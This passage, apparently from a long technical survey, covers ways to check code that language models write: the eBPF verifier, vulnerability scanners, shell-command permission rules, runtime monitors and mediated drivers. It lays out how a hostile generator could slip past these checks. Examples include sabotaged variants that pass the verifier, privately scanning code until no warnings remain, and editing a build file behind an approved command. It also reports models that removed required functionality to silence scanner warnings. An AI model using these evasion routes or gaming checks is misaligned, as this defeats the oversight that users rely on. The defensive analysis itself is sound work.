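WebAssembly and Native Client, two systems for running untrusted code in web browsers, avoid many of these false alarms by checking less in advance. WebAssembly is a bytecode in which a jump can go only to the start or end of an enclosing block, and every function declares the types of its arguments. A validator can confirm in one pass that each instruction receives values of the right types and that each direct call goes to a function the program defines or imports. Google's Native Client, which WebAssembly has since replaced, applied similar checks to ordinary processor instructions. Its rules prevented instructions from crossing the boundary between 32-byte blocks and forced every computed jump to land at the start of a block, so a validator could find all the instructions that might ever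 run. These properties are decidable because the designers restricted the code to make them so. Neither validator predicts which addresses a program will use, so WebAssembly checks memory accesses while the program runs, and Native Client relied on hardware protection and extra instructions. Neither guarantees that a program ends, so an infinite loop can pass validation.

### Safe programs that the verifier rejects

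The verifier describes each register separately, so it can lose information about how two registers relate. *Keel* (Cai, Chang and Nagarakatte, 2026) gives an example in which a program writes two records, one immediately after the other, from the start of an 800-byte buffer. If the first takes up *u* bytes, the program allows the second at most 800 − *u*, so the second can never go past byte 800. The verifier separately records that *u* and 800 − *u* are each between 0 and 800. Adding the two ranges gives a possible end at byte 1,600, so the verifier rejects a safe program.

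The verifier can also raise false alarms about paths that no run can take. Suppose the known bits of a value fix it at exactly 15, while its tracked range is 0 to 15. At a test for "at most 10", an older version of the verifier checked only the range, so it followed the impossible branch and narrowed the range to 0 to 10. Combining this with the known bits gave a minimum of 15 and a maximum of 10. This contradiction meant that the branch was dead, but the verifier reset the range to "any value" and continued, so it might then reject the program for something that could never happen.

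Faults of this kind affected the kernel for more than three years. Vishwanathan and colleagues cite an incident with Cilium, a widely used networking tool, in which the verifier rejected valid programs after a machine restarted. Rejecting a valid program causes no memory error, but in this case it disconnected an entire cluster of production machines from the network.

Their remedy is a quick test for whether the range and the known bits have any value in common. Take the range 7 to 9 and the tristate number x10x, which covers 4, 5, 12 and 13. Comparing only the smallest and largest values doesn't reveal a contradiction, because 7 to 9 lies between 4 and 13. The new test jumps from 7 to the next value that fits the known bits, which is 12. Since 12 is above 9, the two descriptions share no value and the branch is dead. The existing verifier rejected all five test programs with unsafe operations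 on dead branches, and the modified one accepted them.

The modified verifier gave the same verdicts as the existing one on 5,563 configurations of real and test programs, and took 1.48% longer on average. Every program in these suites already received the verdict its developers expected, so the comparison doesn't measure how often such false alarms occur in practice. Kernel developers have adopted the function that jumps to the next value, and have since replaced the four ranges with two "circular" ones that can wrap past zero.

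### Defects in the verifier

Accepting an unsafe program would be a far more serious error. If a mistake in the verifier's arithmetic gave an index a maximum of 63 when it could be 1,000, the verifier would approve a read far outside the array. Vishwanathan, Shachnai and colleagues (2023) report in *Verifying the Verifier* that the code that tracks values has caused several high-profile vulnerabilities. Their tool, Agni, translates this part of the verifier's C code into logical formulas. A solver then searches for values that violate the soundness condition.

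The team ran Agni on 16 kernel versions, from 4.14 to 5.19. It found 27 previously unknown bugs, which kernel developers had since fixed with unrelated patches. For about 97% of the soundness violations, the team could generate an eBPF program of at most three instructions in which the actual value differed from what the verifier had recorded. Because such short programs trigger them, the bugs are unlikely to be merely theoretical. The team proved that the verifier's value tracking is sound in the newer versions.

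Keeping such a proof up to date has taken continued work. *Fixing Latent Unsound Abstract Operators in the eBPF Verifier*, by Shachnai, Vishwanathan and colleagues, reports that the 32-bit and 64-bit forms of the bitwise operations "and", "or" and "xor" were unsound on their own. No program could exploit this, because a step that all operations share corrected the results. Developers then made the shared step more complicated, and from version 6.4 Agni ran for weeks without finishing. The researchers wanted to check the operations and the shared step separately, which works only if each operation is sound by itself. The kernel developers accepted their patches for the six operations, and the proof then succeeded for versions up to 6.8.

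According to a talk at the 2024 Linux Plumbers Conference, most of Agni's checks took minutes by then, and Agni ran regularly against several kernel versions, including code still in development. By 2026 the proofs extended to kernel version 7.1-rc1.

These proofs were correct, but they did not reveal the problem with dead branches because soundness does not rule out false alarms. The soundness condition requires the new description to include every value that can take the branch. If no value can take it, any description satisfies the condition, even a range whose minimum exceeds its maximum.

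Agni also covers only part of the verifier. It omits the rules for skipping paths, for example. *The eBPF Runtime in the Linux Kernel* (2024) notes that nobody had done a comprehensive formal study of the whole verifier, and says this is difficult because the verifier has many features and changes rapidly.

Adding another checker to reduce false alarms can introduce new misses. One extension, the eBPF Certificate Framework (BCF), lets users supply a mathematical proof when the verifier can't establish safety. For the 800-byte buffer, a 33-step proof shows that the second record always ends within the buffer. Safety doesn't depend on who wrote the proof, but it does depend on the code that checks it. Cai and colleagues found 13 bugs in BCF's proof checker, including invalid rules of algebra and steps that it accepted without checking. They showed that someone could use a forged proof to get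 an unsafe program accepted.

Keel, their replacement, is a proof checker that they have proved correct. It rejects the forged proofs and accepts every valid proof that BCF accepts in their tests. Its guarantee still assumes that the verifier states the right condition to prove and that the C compiler works.

Even a perfect verifier would leave the other assumptions in place. *eBPF Security in the Wild* (Chen, Ming and colleagues, 2026) collects eBPF vulnerabilities from kernel patches, automated bug reports and public databases. Most were in the runtime, which contains the helpers, maps and other code that a program uses as it runs. Fewer were in the verifier or the compiler that produces machine code. Part of this difference may reflect where people look, since the testing tool the researchers studied mostly found one narrow group of runtime failures. But the pattern fits how the guarantee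 works, because the verifier can confirm that a program calls a helper correctly but has to assume that the helper itself works correctly.

### Programs that language models write

Language models now write eBPF programs, including schedulers, which decide when and on which processor each task runs. A Linux framework called sched_ext lets users load a scheduler as a set of eBPF functions. *MorphSched* (2026), which describes a system that generates such schedulers, explains that the kernel can reject an invalid scheduler when a user loads it and remove one that leaves tasks stalled. The second protection is necessary because a scheduler can pass the verifier and still leave a task waiting forever, even if each of its functions finishes quickly and touches only permitted memory.

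*Towards Agentic OS* (2025) presents SchedCP, a framework in which language-model agents choose and write schedulers. A separate component validates each scheduler and issues a signed token that allows a monitored trial. If performance gets worse, the system returns to the previous scheduler. The agent therefore never needs full control of the machine. These measures address speed and fairness, which the verifier does not guarantee.

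The verifier can also give a model feedback, though its error messages are hard to use. *Characterizing and Bridging the Diagnostic Gap in eBPF Verifier Rejections* (2026) explains that a message marks where verification stopped, which may be far from where the program went wrong. In the 800-byte example, the message would point to the second write, although the verifier lost the necessary information when it calculated the remaining space. The paper's tool, bpfix, finds where such information was lost. A model repaired 38 of 75 rejected programs at the first attempt with bpfix, and 22 without it. The kernel's verifier accepted every repair counted. Acceptance alone would not show that a repaired program still does its job, because the verifier would also accept a version that left out the write it had rejected.

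Programs that pass the verifier can still contain serious bugs. *Heimdall* (2026), which describes a system that translates older eBPF programs into Rust, lists nine classes of bug that the verifier accepts. Using Claude Opus 4.6, the system found and fixed nine such bugs in real software, and developers have acknowledged and fixed eight of them. One program reported shell commands in a buffer longer than most commands, and the unused part contained what looked like kernel addresses. The verifier usually forbids programs from reading memory they have not written, but it makes an exception for tracing programs with a certain privilege. In another class of bug, a program ignores a helper function's error and uses the buffer anyway. These programs access only permitted memory, so the verifier's guarantee holds even though their output is wrong or reveals too much.

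### The four variants

Suppose `total` becomes an eBPF program that reads the cap and up to 1,000 amounts from a map and stores the total there. The loop needs a fixed limit because the verifier must be able to follow it to its end.

The *file-writing* variant cannot write its file from eBPF code. No eBPF instruction can access the file system, and the verifier rejects calls to any helper that is not on the program's list. If that list includes no helper that writes files, the author would need a flaw in the kernel itself. This protection is much stronger than that of restricted Python, where the file functions still exist, but it covers only the code that runs in the kernel. An ordinary program usually loads the eBPF program and reads its results, and the verifier does not check the ordinary program. A saboteur could have the eBPF program leave the amounts in the map and the ordinary program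 write them to a file.

The verifier accepts the other three variants. With the *single-value* variant, it follows the branch for the one bad cap, which random tests would almost certainly miss. It would reject the program if that branch wrote outside the map, but the branch only adds one cent to a number, which is a safe operation.

The *long-list* variant reads 64 amounts instead of 1,000, so it makes fewer memory accesses that need checking. The verifier might even lead a model to introduce this defect. If the model's program keeps exceeding the instruction budget, the model could lower the loop's limit until the program passes, and the program would then silently ignore the end of every long list.

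The *misread* variant passes because limiting only the payments is as safe for memory as limiting both payments and refunds. The verifier checks the addresses that a program uses, but it has no rule for what the total should be.

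## Text patterns and vulnerability scanners

The kernel's verifier rejects every program it can't show to be safe. A *vulnerability scanner* instead searches source code for known mistakes, reports the lines where it finds one, and passes everything else. The deny lists in restricted Python also allow anything they don't name, but companies mostly run scanners to find accidental flaws, not to confine a program. A scanner's rules range from a few characters of text to queries about how data moves through a program.

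### Three levels of rule

Suppose a team wants to stop generated functions from saving customers' amounts to disk. The simplest rule is a *regular expression*, a pattern that describes a sequence of characters. The expression `open\(` matches the letters "open" followed by a bracket, wherever they appear in the text. It catches a file-writing variant of `total` that calls Python's `open`, but it misses this one, which saves the amounts through a data library called pandas:

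```python
import pandas as pd

def total(amounts, cap):
    rows = list(amounts)
    pd.Series(rows).to_csv("amounts.csv")
    return sum(max(-cap, min(a, cap)) for a in rows)
```

The same rule raises a false alarm on the correct version if its author adds the comment `# never calls open()`.

A pattern over the syntax tree avoids the false alarm. Bandit, a scanner for Python, works this way, and so does Semgrep, a scanner whose rules look like fragments of the code they match. The Semgrep pattern `open(...)` matches any call to a function named `open`, whatever the arguments and spacing, and ignores comments. It still misses the pandas version, which never calls `open`. The team could add the pattern `$X.to_csv(...)`, where `$X` stands for any expression, and then another pattern for the next library. But each addition would also match legitimate exports, because the pattern describes a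 call but not where its data came from.

A *data-flow query* takes the origin into account. CodeQL, a scanner from GitHub, turns source code into a database that, as *Security of LLM-generated Code* (2026) explains, includes graphs of how data moves through the program. A query can then ask whether data from a *source*, here the parameter `amounts`, can reach a *sink*, here any function that writes a file. In the example, the query would follow the amounts into `rows`, then into the pandas series, and finally into `to_csv`. (Semgrep can also follow data, but many of its rules are plain patterns.)

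The table compares the three rules. The property the team cares about is that the program doesn't save the amounts.

| Program | Regular expression `open\(` | Tree pattern `open(...)` | Data-flow query |
|---|---|---|---|
| Saves the amounts with `open` | Caught | Caught | Caught |
| Saves the amounts with pandas | Missed | Missed | Caught, if the query covers pandas |
| Correct, with the comment `# never calls open()` | False alarm | Passed | Passed |
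| Correct, and reads a settings file with `open` | False alarm | False alarm | Passed |

The condition in the second row is met only if someone has recorded that `to_csv` writes a file and that a pandas series contains the data it was built from. If either entry is missing, the query can't trace the data to the file and reports nothing. *Static Analysis Guidance for Secure LLM Code Generation* (Lunghi, Djire and colleagues, 2026) cites research that found that FlowDroid, an established data-flow analyzer, produces both misses and false alarms because fixed lists of sources and sinks don't suit every kind of application.

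Published rules have the same weaknesses as this toy example. In *CWEval*, Peng, Cui and colleagues (2025) examined a CodeQL rule for functions that check web addresses carelessly, for instance by testing only whether an address contains a trusted name. The rule caught two insecure functions, missed two others that differed only slightly, and flagged a secure one. A programmer can write the same behaviour in many ways, and a rule matches only those its author described.

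### Permission rules for shell commands

Text patterns also control which commands a coding agent may run. Agents such as Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex do much of their work by sending commands to a *shell*, the program that interprets typed commands and starts other programs. To avoid approving every command, users can write rules that allow or block certain commands in advance, such as a rule that allows any command beginning with `make test`.

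The agent's software compares the rule with the command's text before the shell interprets it. The shell then fills in variables, expands wildcards and looks up which program each name refers to. The command `ls $FOLDER` lists whichever folder the variable is set to when the command runs, so the text alone doesn't determine the result.

The program that the shell starts may also take instructions from outside the command. `make test` runs whatever steps a file in the project lists under "test", and a coding agent can often edit that file. A user who allows `make test` has approved only the text of the command, so the steps it runs can change afterwards.

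As with restricted Python, rules that allow a few exact commands are safer than rules that block dangerous ones. But neither kind limits what a command does once it is running. To limit that, Claude Code and Codex can run commands in a sandbox, where the operating system restricts which files and network connections they can use. These restrictions apply however the agent words the command. With a sandbox in place, permission rules mainly determine when to interrupt the user.

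### Scanners compared with human reviewers

*Recall* and *precision* measure a scanner's accuracy. Recall is the share of insecure programs that the scanner flags, so a scanner with 79% recall misses 21% of them. Precision is the share of flagged programs that are insecure, and the remaining flags are false alarms.

Meta built a detector for CyberSecEval, its benchmark for insecure generated code. *Newer and Bigger, but Safer?* (Santos de Moura, Matuschek and colleagues, 2026) cites a recall of 79% for this detector, measured against manual labels. CodeShield, Meta's filter for code that a model has just produced, builds on the same detector. If the same recall held in everyday use, CodeShield would miss about one in five insecure programs.

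Peng and colleagues reran CyberSecEval's detector on the 1,916 samples that the benchmark lists as vulnerable, and it flagged only 562. They attribute this to the samples being incomplete fragments with syntax errors and missing dependencies. A scanner that has to parse code may fail on such fragments, and the failure can look the same as a clean result.

Other comparisons with human judgement have found much lower recall. The developers of SecurityEval, an older benchmark, looked for one specific weakness in each program GitHub Copilot wrote for them. According to Santos de Moura and colleagues, CodeQL found the weakness in 18% of the programs, while manual inspection found it in 74%.

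In *Persistent Human Feedback, LLMs, and Static Analyzers for Secure Code Generation*, Firouzi and Ghafari (2026) had reviewers label 1,080 Python programs written by GPT-4o. The reviewers checked each program only for the one weakness its task was designed to elicit, and found it in 39% of the programs.

| Scanner | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| CodeQL | 34% | 67% |
| Semgrep | 54% | 52% |
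| Both agree | 30% | 76% |

Semgrep missed nearly half of the vulnerable programs, and nearly half of its reports were wrong. The two kinds of error happened to cancel out in the totals, so Semgrep passed 60% of the programs as secure and the reviewers passed 61%. A study that reported only these totals would make Semgrep look almost perfect.

Scanners also give conflicting results, sometimes about whether code has improved. *LLM-CSEC* (2025) compared C and C++ programs that models wrote as ordinary assistants with programs they wrote as assistants set up to write secure code. CodeQL found fewer types of weakness in the second group (29, down from 37), which suggests progress, but Snyk Code, a commercial scanner, found more (12, up from 10).

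### Scanners compared with working attacks

Reviewers can be wrong too, so some researchers attack the running program instead. BaxBench takes this approach on 392 backend tasks in six programming languages, using exploits written by security experts. The exploits succeeded against about half of the working programs. Vero, Mündler and colleagues (2025) chose exploits over scanners in *BaxBench* partly because scanners miss vulnerabilities and raise false alarms. A successful exploit proves that the program is insecure.

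Lunghi and colleagues ran Semgrep and Bandit on generated Python programs and compared the warnings with each benchmark's own security test. The table gives results for one model, DeepSeek-V4.1-flash, and includes only programs that worked. The last column is calculated from their other figures.

| Benchmark | Test of security | Working programs | Insecure | Insecure programs flagged | Secure programs flagged |
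|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SecEvalPlus | Security tests | 347 | 62.0% | 4.2% | 2% |
| BaxBench (84 Python tasks) | Exploits | 166 | 41.0% | 32.4% | 36% |
| RiskyPy | A language model as judge | 211 | 45.5% | 93.8% | 86% |

The scanners missed more than 95% of the insecure programs on SecEvalPlus. Many of the weaknesses it covers have no typical syntax for a pattern to match. Recall on SecEvalPlus was similar for the two other models in the study, at 5.3% and 5.6%.

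On BaxBench, the scanners flagged secure applications slightly more often than exploitable ones, so the warnings didn't help tell them apart. The most frequent warning was about programs that accept connections on every network address of the machine, which is often a mistake but is explicitly required by the BaxBench tasks. The warnings were somewhat more informative for applications written by another model, Qwen2.5-72B. Of its flagged applications, 68% were exploitable, compared with 61% of all its working ones.

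RiskyPy shows that scanners can have high recall and still flag most secure code. The benchmark includes only tasks on which Bandit or Semgrep had flagged a model's solution, so the scanners flagged most solutions, including 86% of the secure ones. The security verdicts are also less certain here. Two experts who labelled 50 of the programs agreed on only 66% of them, and the judge agreed with each expert slightly more often.

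Exploits and security tests also miss flaws, and a program counts as "secure" in the first two rows if no test broke it. *AutoBaxBuilder* (2025), which describes a system that generates such benchmarks automatically, reports exploits that match or outperform the expert-written ones on the same BaxBench tasks. Some of the scanners' apparent false alarms may therefore be real flaws that no exploit reached. The scanners' misses are more certain, because an attack worked where the scanners had reported nothing.

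### Flaws that a solver found

Blain and Noiseux (2026), in *Broken by Default*, used a solver instead of attacks. Their main example is a line that many models write in C:

```c
int* buf = malloc(n * sizeof(int));
```

The line requests memory for `n` integers of four bytes each. In 32-bit arithmetic, results of 2³² or more wrap around. If `n` is 1,073,741,825, the product is 4,294,967,300, which wraps to 4. The program then has four bytes of memory for more than a billion integers, and it will write far past the end.

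The solver found a value that violated a safety condition in 90 of 250 generated C and Python programs. Semgrep, Bandit, CodeQL and three scanners for C together flagged only two of the 90, and CodeQL flagged none. Both detections were coincidental, because Semgrep was warning about a different function in the same code.

These results need some caution, partly because Blain and Noiseux founded the company that makes COBALT, the tool that performed best. The overflow check also lets the solver choose any value of `n`, even one the rest of the program could never produce. On most current computers, the multiplication uses 64 bits and doesn't wrap for this particular value. However, Blain and Noiseux ran demonstrations for seven selected flaws of various kinds, and six worked.

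They are only partly right to call the scanners' failure structural on the grounds that patterns can't do arithmetic. COBALT uses text and tree patterns to find suspicious lines before it calls the solver, and a scanner could use a similar pattern to flag every multiplication inside `malloc`. That would catch these programs but also flag many harmless ones, and only reasoning about the possible values of `n` can separate the two.

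### Clean code that does not work

The easiest way to avoid scanner warnings is to write a program that does nothing, so any score that counts warnings without checking whether the code works rewards broken programs.

In *Constrained Decoding for Secure Code Generation*, Fu, Baker and colleagues (2024) introduced CodeGuard+, a benchmark of 91 prompts in C, C++ and Python with tests of correctness. They used it to re-examine a training method meant to make a small model, CodeGen, write safer code. The method raised the share of secure programs from 54% to 72%, but the share that were both secure and correct rose only from 26% to 29%, so most of the apparent gain in security came at the expense of working code.

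The same thing can happen when a model receives scanner warnings as feedback. Lunghi and colleagues tested a method that runs Semgrep after each line the model writes. If Semgrep raises a warning, the method deletes the code from that line on, adds the warning to the prompt and lets the model continue. On BaxBench, models removed the required network setting in 79 of 83 cases, even though the prompt told them to put the task's requirements first. The tests could then no longer reach the application.

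For DeepSeek, the share of applications with a Semgrep warning fell from 34.1% to 3.6%, and the share that were successfully exploited fell from 32.1% to 22.2%. But the share that worked also fell, from 65.9% to 48.0%, which may explain some of the drop in successful exploits, since an application that nobody can reach is hard to attack. The share that both worked and withstood attack fell from 38.9% to 28.6%.

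Even when programs keep working, fewer warnings don't reliably mean better security. On RiskyPy, methods that used scanner feedback significantly increased the share of working programs without warnings in all 12 comparisons, but security as assessed by the judge improved significantly in only two. Once a method uses a scanner's feedback, that scanner is no longer an independent measure of the result.

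### The case for scanners

Scanners take far less time and computation than the alternatives. Pourleyli, Urmi and Melo (2026), in *Beyond Static Guarantees*, ran Bandit and Semgrep on 1,355 Python files in 77 seconds. They then had language-model agents look for flaws in the 654 files without warnings and try to exploit what they found, which took 28.7 hours and about 96 million tokens. A team can scan every change to its code, but running such agents that often would hardly be practical.

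A scanner also checks code that never runs during a test. If an unsafe call is in an error handler, a pattern can match it without running the handler, while an exploit has to reach the handler first.

Scanners are most useful for mistakes that recur in a recognizable form, and language models often repeat themselves. Santos de Moura and colleagues tested 32 models on the CWEval benchmark, which has 119 tasks in five languages, with separate tests for function and security. Almost all the models wrote code that copied an outside message into a log without removing line breaks, which allows the sender to forge log entries. The Python samples the researchers inspected shared one construction, so a single well-written rule might catch many of them.

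Newer models can also make mistakes that older models avoided. In the same study, Gemini 3.1 Pro often wrote code in which integers could overflow, while Gemini 2.5 Pro almost never did. Santos de Moura and colleagues advise developers to repeat their security checks whenever they change models, and a scan is the easiest check to repeat.

Warnings can help a model improve its code when the fix is small and the warning fits the task. When a scanner reported warnings during generation, the share of DeepSeek's RiskyPy programs that both worked and were secure rose from 52.5% to 64.4%. Warnings to replace an unsafe library for reading XML files were among the more successful. Asking the model to criticize and revise its own work without a scanner achieved almost the same result (63.5%) but used 18.3 times as many tokens as ordinary generation, compared with 1.7 times for the scanner method.

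Many scanner warnings have little to do with security. *The Illusion of Safety* (2026) reports that two C++ scanners, cppcheck and clang-tidy, flagged between 28% and 59% of programs, and that most of cppcheck's findings concerned code quality. A team that wants a short list of likely flaws could keep only the warnings that two scanners agree on. In Firouzi and Ghafari's comparison, this raised precision to 76% but missed 70% of the vulnerable programs.

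### What a clean scan leaves open

If the scanner could parse the program, a clean scan guarantees only that none of the installed rules matched it. The scan provides no information about flaws that no rule covers, which can include whole categories of vulnerability.

Pourleyli and colleagues confirmed exploitable flaws in 83 of the 654 files that had passed both scanners, or 12.7%. In 15 cases the program used a predictable random-number generator for a purpose that needs an unpredictable one. Neither scanner reported a weakness in this category in any of the 1,355 files. In another six cases the program did not check whether the user had permission to perform an action. Such a flaw is hard to detect with a text pattern because a line is missing, and only the program's purpose determines whether that line should be there.

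The 12.7% isn't an estimate for everyday code, because most of the confirmed flaws came from RedCode, a collection of deliberately risky programs. The same language model proposed the flaws and judged whether the attacks had worked, so it could have confirmed its own mistakes. But the agents attacked only the files in which they already suspected flaws, so the remaining files may contain more.

A clean scan is even weaker evidence of security when the code generator is hostile. Many Semgrep and CodeQL rules are public, so the generator can scan its program privately and revise it until no warnings remain.

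The single-value, long-list and misread variants of `total` would all pass an ordinary security scan, because a wrong sum is not a known type of vulnerability. A team could write its own rules to catch them. For the misread variant, a data-flow query could require every refund to pass through a lower limit before it reaches the result. But a team would write this query only after realizing that the cap should apply to refunds, and by then it could expose the defect more easily by running the function once with a refund larger than the cap.

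## Checking each action while generated code runs

Filters, verifiers and scanners check a program before it runs. A monitor checks each action as the program attempts it. This avoids the need to predict what the program will do, but each check is based only on what the program has done so far in that run.

### A monitor with two states

*Enforceable Security Policies* (Schneider, 2000) describes a monitor as an *automaton*, a simple machine that is always in one of several states and moves between them by fixed rules. Before the program takes each action, the monitor looks for a rule that covers the current state and that action. If it finds one, it allows the action and moves to the state given by the rule. If it finds none, it ends the program.

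Take the policy "no network send after reading a private file", a slightly narrower version of Schneider's own example. It needs two states, "clean" and "exposed", and every run starts in "clean":

- In "clean", reading a private file leads to "exposed". Any other action leaves the state as it is.
- In "exposed", any action except a network send leaves the state as it is. No rule covers a send.

Suppose a program tries to take these five steps:

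| Step | Action | State before | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Read a public settings file | Clean | Goes ahead |
| 2 | Request exchange rates over the network | Clean | Goes ahead |
| 3 | Read the private customer file | Clean | Goes ahead, and the state becomes "exposed" |
| 4 | Write a summary to disk | Exposed | Goes ahead |
| 5 | Request newer exchange rates | Exposed | The monitor ends the program |

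The monitor is present on every run, so it guarantees that no run contains a send after a private read, even on inputs that nobody tested.

The request in step 5 would have revealed nothing private, so stopping it is a false alarm if the aim is to prevent leaks, but the policy as written forbids it. Schneider notes that monitors said to prevent leaks actually enforce a stricter rule like this one.

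Step 4 shows that the policy also has a gap. The summary may contain customer data, but nobody has marked the new file as private. A second program could read the file and send it while that program's own monitor was still in the "clean" state. To close the gap, the policy would have to treat every file written in the "exposed" state as private.

### Conditions for the guarantee

The monitor must detect every relevant action. In the example, "send" must cover every way of getting a message out, including asking an email program to send it. Schneider warns that some may be hidden deep in the system. If the policy's author overlooks one, messages can still get out even if the monitor enforces the rule correctly. The program must also be unable to change the monitor's state or rules, or it could reset the state to "clean".

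The monitor must be able to decide based on the actions so far, using the memory it has. In the example, it needs only enough memory to record whether the program has read a private file.

Finally, the monitor must be able to stop the violation before it happens. Schneider's example of a policy that fails this condition is a limit on how many seconds anyone may wait for a resource. A monitor can notice that time is running out, but time keeps passing even if it ends the program. The monitor can enforce a limit measured in program steps instead, because a program that has ended takes no more steps.

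Stopping a program in time can also cause problems. If the program moves money by debiting one account and then crediting another, a monitor that stops it between the two actions leaves the transfer half done.

### What a monitor cannot establish

Schneider proved that monitors of this kind can enforce only *safety properties*, rules that something bad never happens. A monitor observes one run at a time, so whether the policy allows a run can't depend on other runs. It can't observe future actions, so no later action may make up for a violation. It must also reject a bad run after a finite number of actions. Every forbidden run must therefore contain a definite point at which it violates the policy.

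There is no point during a run at which a promise that something good will eventually happen has definitely been broken. Schneider considers a seller who has taken a customer's payment. A monitor can prevent the seller's program from doing anything except deliver the service, but the program can still stop and deliver nothing. However long the customer has waited, delivery could still come later.

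A monitor of this kind also can't determine exactly whether a program leaks a secret through permitted actions. Suppose a program may read a medical record and send the fixed message "finished". If it sends the message only when the patient has a certain illness, the message reveals the diagnosis, but a program that always sends it reveals nothing. When the patient has the illness, the two programs can produce identical runs. They differ in what they would have done with the record of a patient without it.

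Sensitive data can also escape a monitor by passing through a language model. *Agent Skill Security* (2026) describes a monitor that marked sensitive data and tracked it from one tool to the next. The monitor missed a leak in which the model paraphrased the data, because the monitor could not track information through the model.

Even when nothing leaks, a permitted action may be the wrong one. A program with permission to write to a disk can write to the wrong place. The monitor can catch this only if it has a description of what the program was supposed to do.

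### Drivers that may only propose

Hu and colleagues propose a design that supplies this knowledge for device drivers. A driver is a program that turns the kernel's requests, such as "write this data to disk", into commands for a particular device. In their scenario, a language model writes a new driver to suit each installation's hardware and workload. If the driver overwrites the wrong part of a disk, correcting the driver won't restore the data.

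Because the generator may be hostile, they trust nothing the driver reports. They also doubt that a proof could establish in advance that the driver can be trusted, since a hostile generator need not supply one and no model of real hardware is complete. Each new driver would also need its own proof.

In their solution, the driver has no access to the device and can only propose commands to a *mediator*, a fixed, handwritten program that carries out a command only if the specification allows it. The specification describes the driver's task, not its code, so it stays the same when the model writes a new driver.

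The mediator keeps three kinds of information: the kernel's outstanding requests, the free slots in the device's command queue, and the areas of memory that the device may use for each request. A write then proceeds as follows:

1. The kernel sends its request to the mediator, which keeps it and passes it to the driver.
2. The driver asks for the free slots and permitted memory. With the answer, it receives a token that it cannot forge, tied to this request and this state of the system.
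3. The driver proposes a command and returns the token.
4. The mediator checks that the token is still valid and compares the command with the original request. Each token works only once, so the driver can't repeat a write by resubmitting it.
5. If everything matches, the mediator carries out the command, reads the device's response and reports the result to the kernel. The specification lists the possible results: success, an error, or a partial write.

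Suppose the kernel asks for eight blocks of data from memory area B to go to disk blocks 100 to 107. The driver proposes to write them from block 200 onwards:

| Part of the command | Specification | Proposal | Check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operation | Write | Write | Passes |
| First disk block | 100 | 200 | Fails |
| Number of blocks | 8 | 8 | Passes |
| Source memory | B | B | Passes |
| Queue slot | Any free slot | A free slot | Passes |

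The mediator rejects the command before anything reaches the disk. Other protections would probably miss the error. Hardware that restricts a device's memory access would accept the command because B is permitted. A monitor that checks commands against the device's rules, but not against the request, would accept it because block 200 exists. Tests would catch the error only if they happened to trigger it.

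The mediator guarantees that the commands carried out always form the beginning of a sequence that the specification allows. This assumes that the specification is right, that the mediator and the code it uses to operate the device work, and that the driver has no other way to reach the device. The driver may still propose no commands, or propose permitted commands that are poor choices. A successful write may also be lost in a power cut unless a separate command makes it permanent.

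The mediator must observe effects at the same level as the specification describes them. A device command specifies whether it is a read or a write, and it can be matched to one request. A file system's writes to individual disk blocks are much harder to interpret. The same block write could be part of creating, deleting or corrupting a folder, and it contains nothing that identifies which user requested it. Writes from different operations also get mixed together. The mediator would have to reconstruct much of the file system to interpret them, which would make it nearly as complicated as the code it was checking. Hu and colleagues therefore recommend checking a file system at the point where programs request operations such as creating a folder or opening a file, although the mediator would have to keep much more information there than for a driver.

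### Measurements from built systems

Hu and colleagues have not built their mediator. They list the overhead of the checks and the size of the mediator as open questions, and they consider it fair to doubt whether drivers would meet the requirements.

The closest measurements come from an older and weaker design. *Device Driver Safety Through a Reference Validation Mechanism* (Williams, Reynolds and colleagues, 2008) describes a monitor for drivers in Nexus, an experimental operating system. For each device, a specification defines an automaton of Schneider's kind, which checks every command to the device. The specification for one network card took 303 lines, compared with 11,849 for its driver. The team estimates that writing a specification takes one to five days.

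To imitate unforeseen malicious drivers, the researchers randomly altered about one in 16,384 of the network driver's commands. Over 1,200 runs, the monitor shut the driver down 1,132 times, and the card survived every run. When they repeated the test without the safety rules, the 31st run left the card permanently unusable, and they stopped. Random changes resemble accidents more than planned attacks, so they also wrote drivers designed to carry out specific attacks on the kernel, and the full system stopped all of them.

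The monitored driver received data as fast as an ordinary one but sent small packets somewhat more slowly. While streaming video, it used about 2.5 times as much processor time as an unmonitored driver inside the Nexus kernel. Checks on a USB controller usually took less than 2 microseconds, but about a fifth took 190 or more, which the team thought was probably too slow for faster USB devices.

These results show that checking every command can be practical for some devices. They don't show how much overhead it would add to compare each command with the kernel's request, because the Nexus monitor doesn't make this comparison. The monitor would therefore have allowed the write to block 200.

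*Agent libOS* (2026) applies mediation to language-model agents. It reports no unauthorized effects and no wrongful refusals among 119 effects in 33 prepared tasks, which involved files, shell commands and other tools. The tasks followed fixed plans instead of a live model's decisions, and the paper cautions that the figures don't estimate the risk in open use.

### Proving a policy before enforcing it

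Someone still has to write the policy that a monitor enforces. Miculicich, Parmar and colleagues (2025), in *VeriGuard*, have a language model write it and then try to prove it correct. The user states a rule in plain language, such as that an agent may not send email to addresses outside the company. VeriGuard then works in five steps:

1. A model writes a *policy function*, a short Python program that allows or denies an action. It also writes *constraints*, which state what must be true before the function runs and what must be true afterwards.
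2. A model looks for ambiguities in the rule and asks the user about them. If no user is available, it chooses the most plausible interpretation.
3. VeriGuard generates tests and revises the function until it passes them.
4. Nagini, a verifier for Python, tries to prove that the function satisfies the constraints. If the proof fails, the model revises its work and tries again, up to a fixed number of times.
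5. When the agent later proposes an action, a model extracts the relevant details from the agent's text, and the policy function decides.

VeriGuard's evaluation used Agent Security Bench, which attacks agents through injected instructions, false memories and hidden triggers. Without a defence, the attacks succeeded in 50% to 64% of attempts on average, depending on the model, and with VeriGuard none succeeded.

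The proof may have contributed little to this result. A simpler defence, in which a language model judged whether each action complied with the rule, also stopped every attack. When the researchers added VeriGuard's components one at a time, the attack success rate fell to zero before they added the proof. The benchmark therefore can't show how much protection the proof adds.

VeriGuard's clearer advantage was that agents finished more of their work. With Claude Sonnet 4, for example, they completed 85.1% of their tasks, compared with 68.3% under the simpler defence. Much depends on what the system does after it detects a violation. The table shows averages for VeriGuard with Gemini 2.5 Flash:

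| Response to a violation | Attacks that succeeded | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| End the whole task | 0% | 0% |
| Block the action | 0% | 38.1% |
| Block only the suspicious tool call | 0% | 44.6% |
| Tell the agent and let it make a new plan | 11.9% | 62.1% |
| Block the tool call and let the agent make a new plan | 0% | 63.3% |

Ending the task, as Schneider's monitor would, stopped every attack but also stopped all useful work. Warning the agent without blocking its actions let some attacks through, because the agent could go ahead anyway.

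### Whether the policy is the right one

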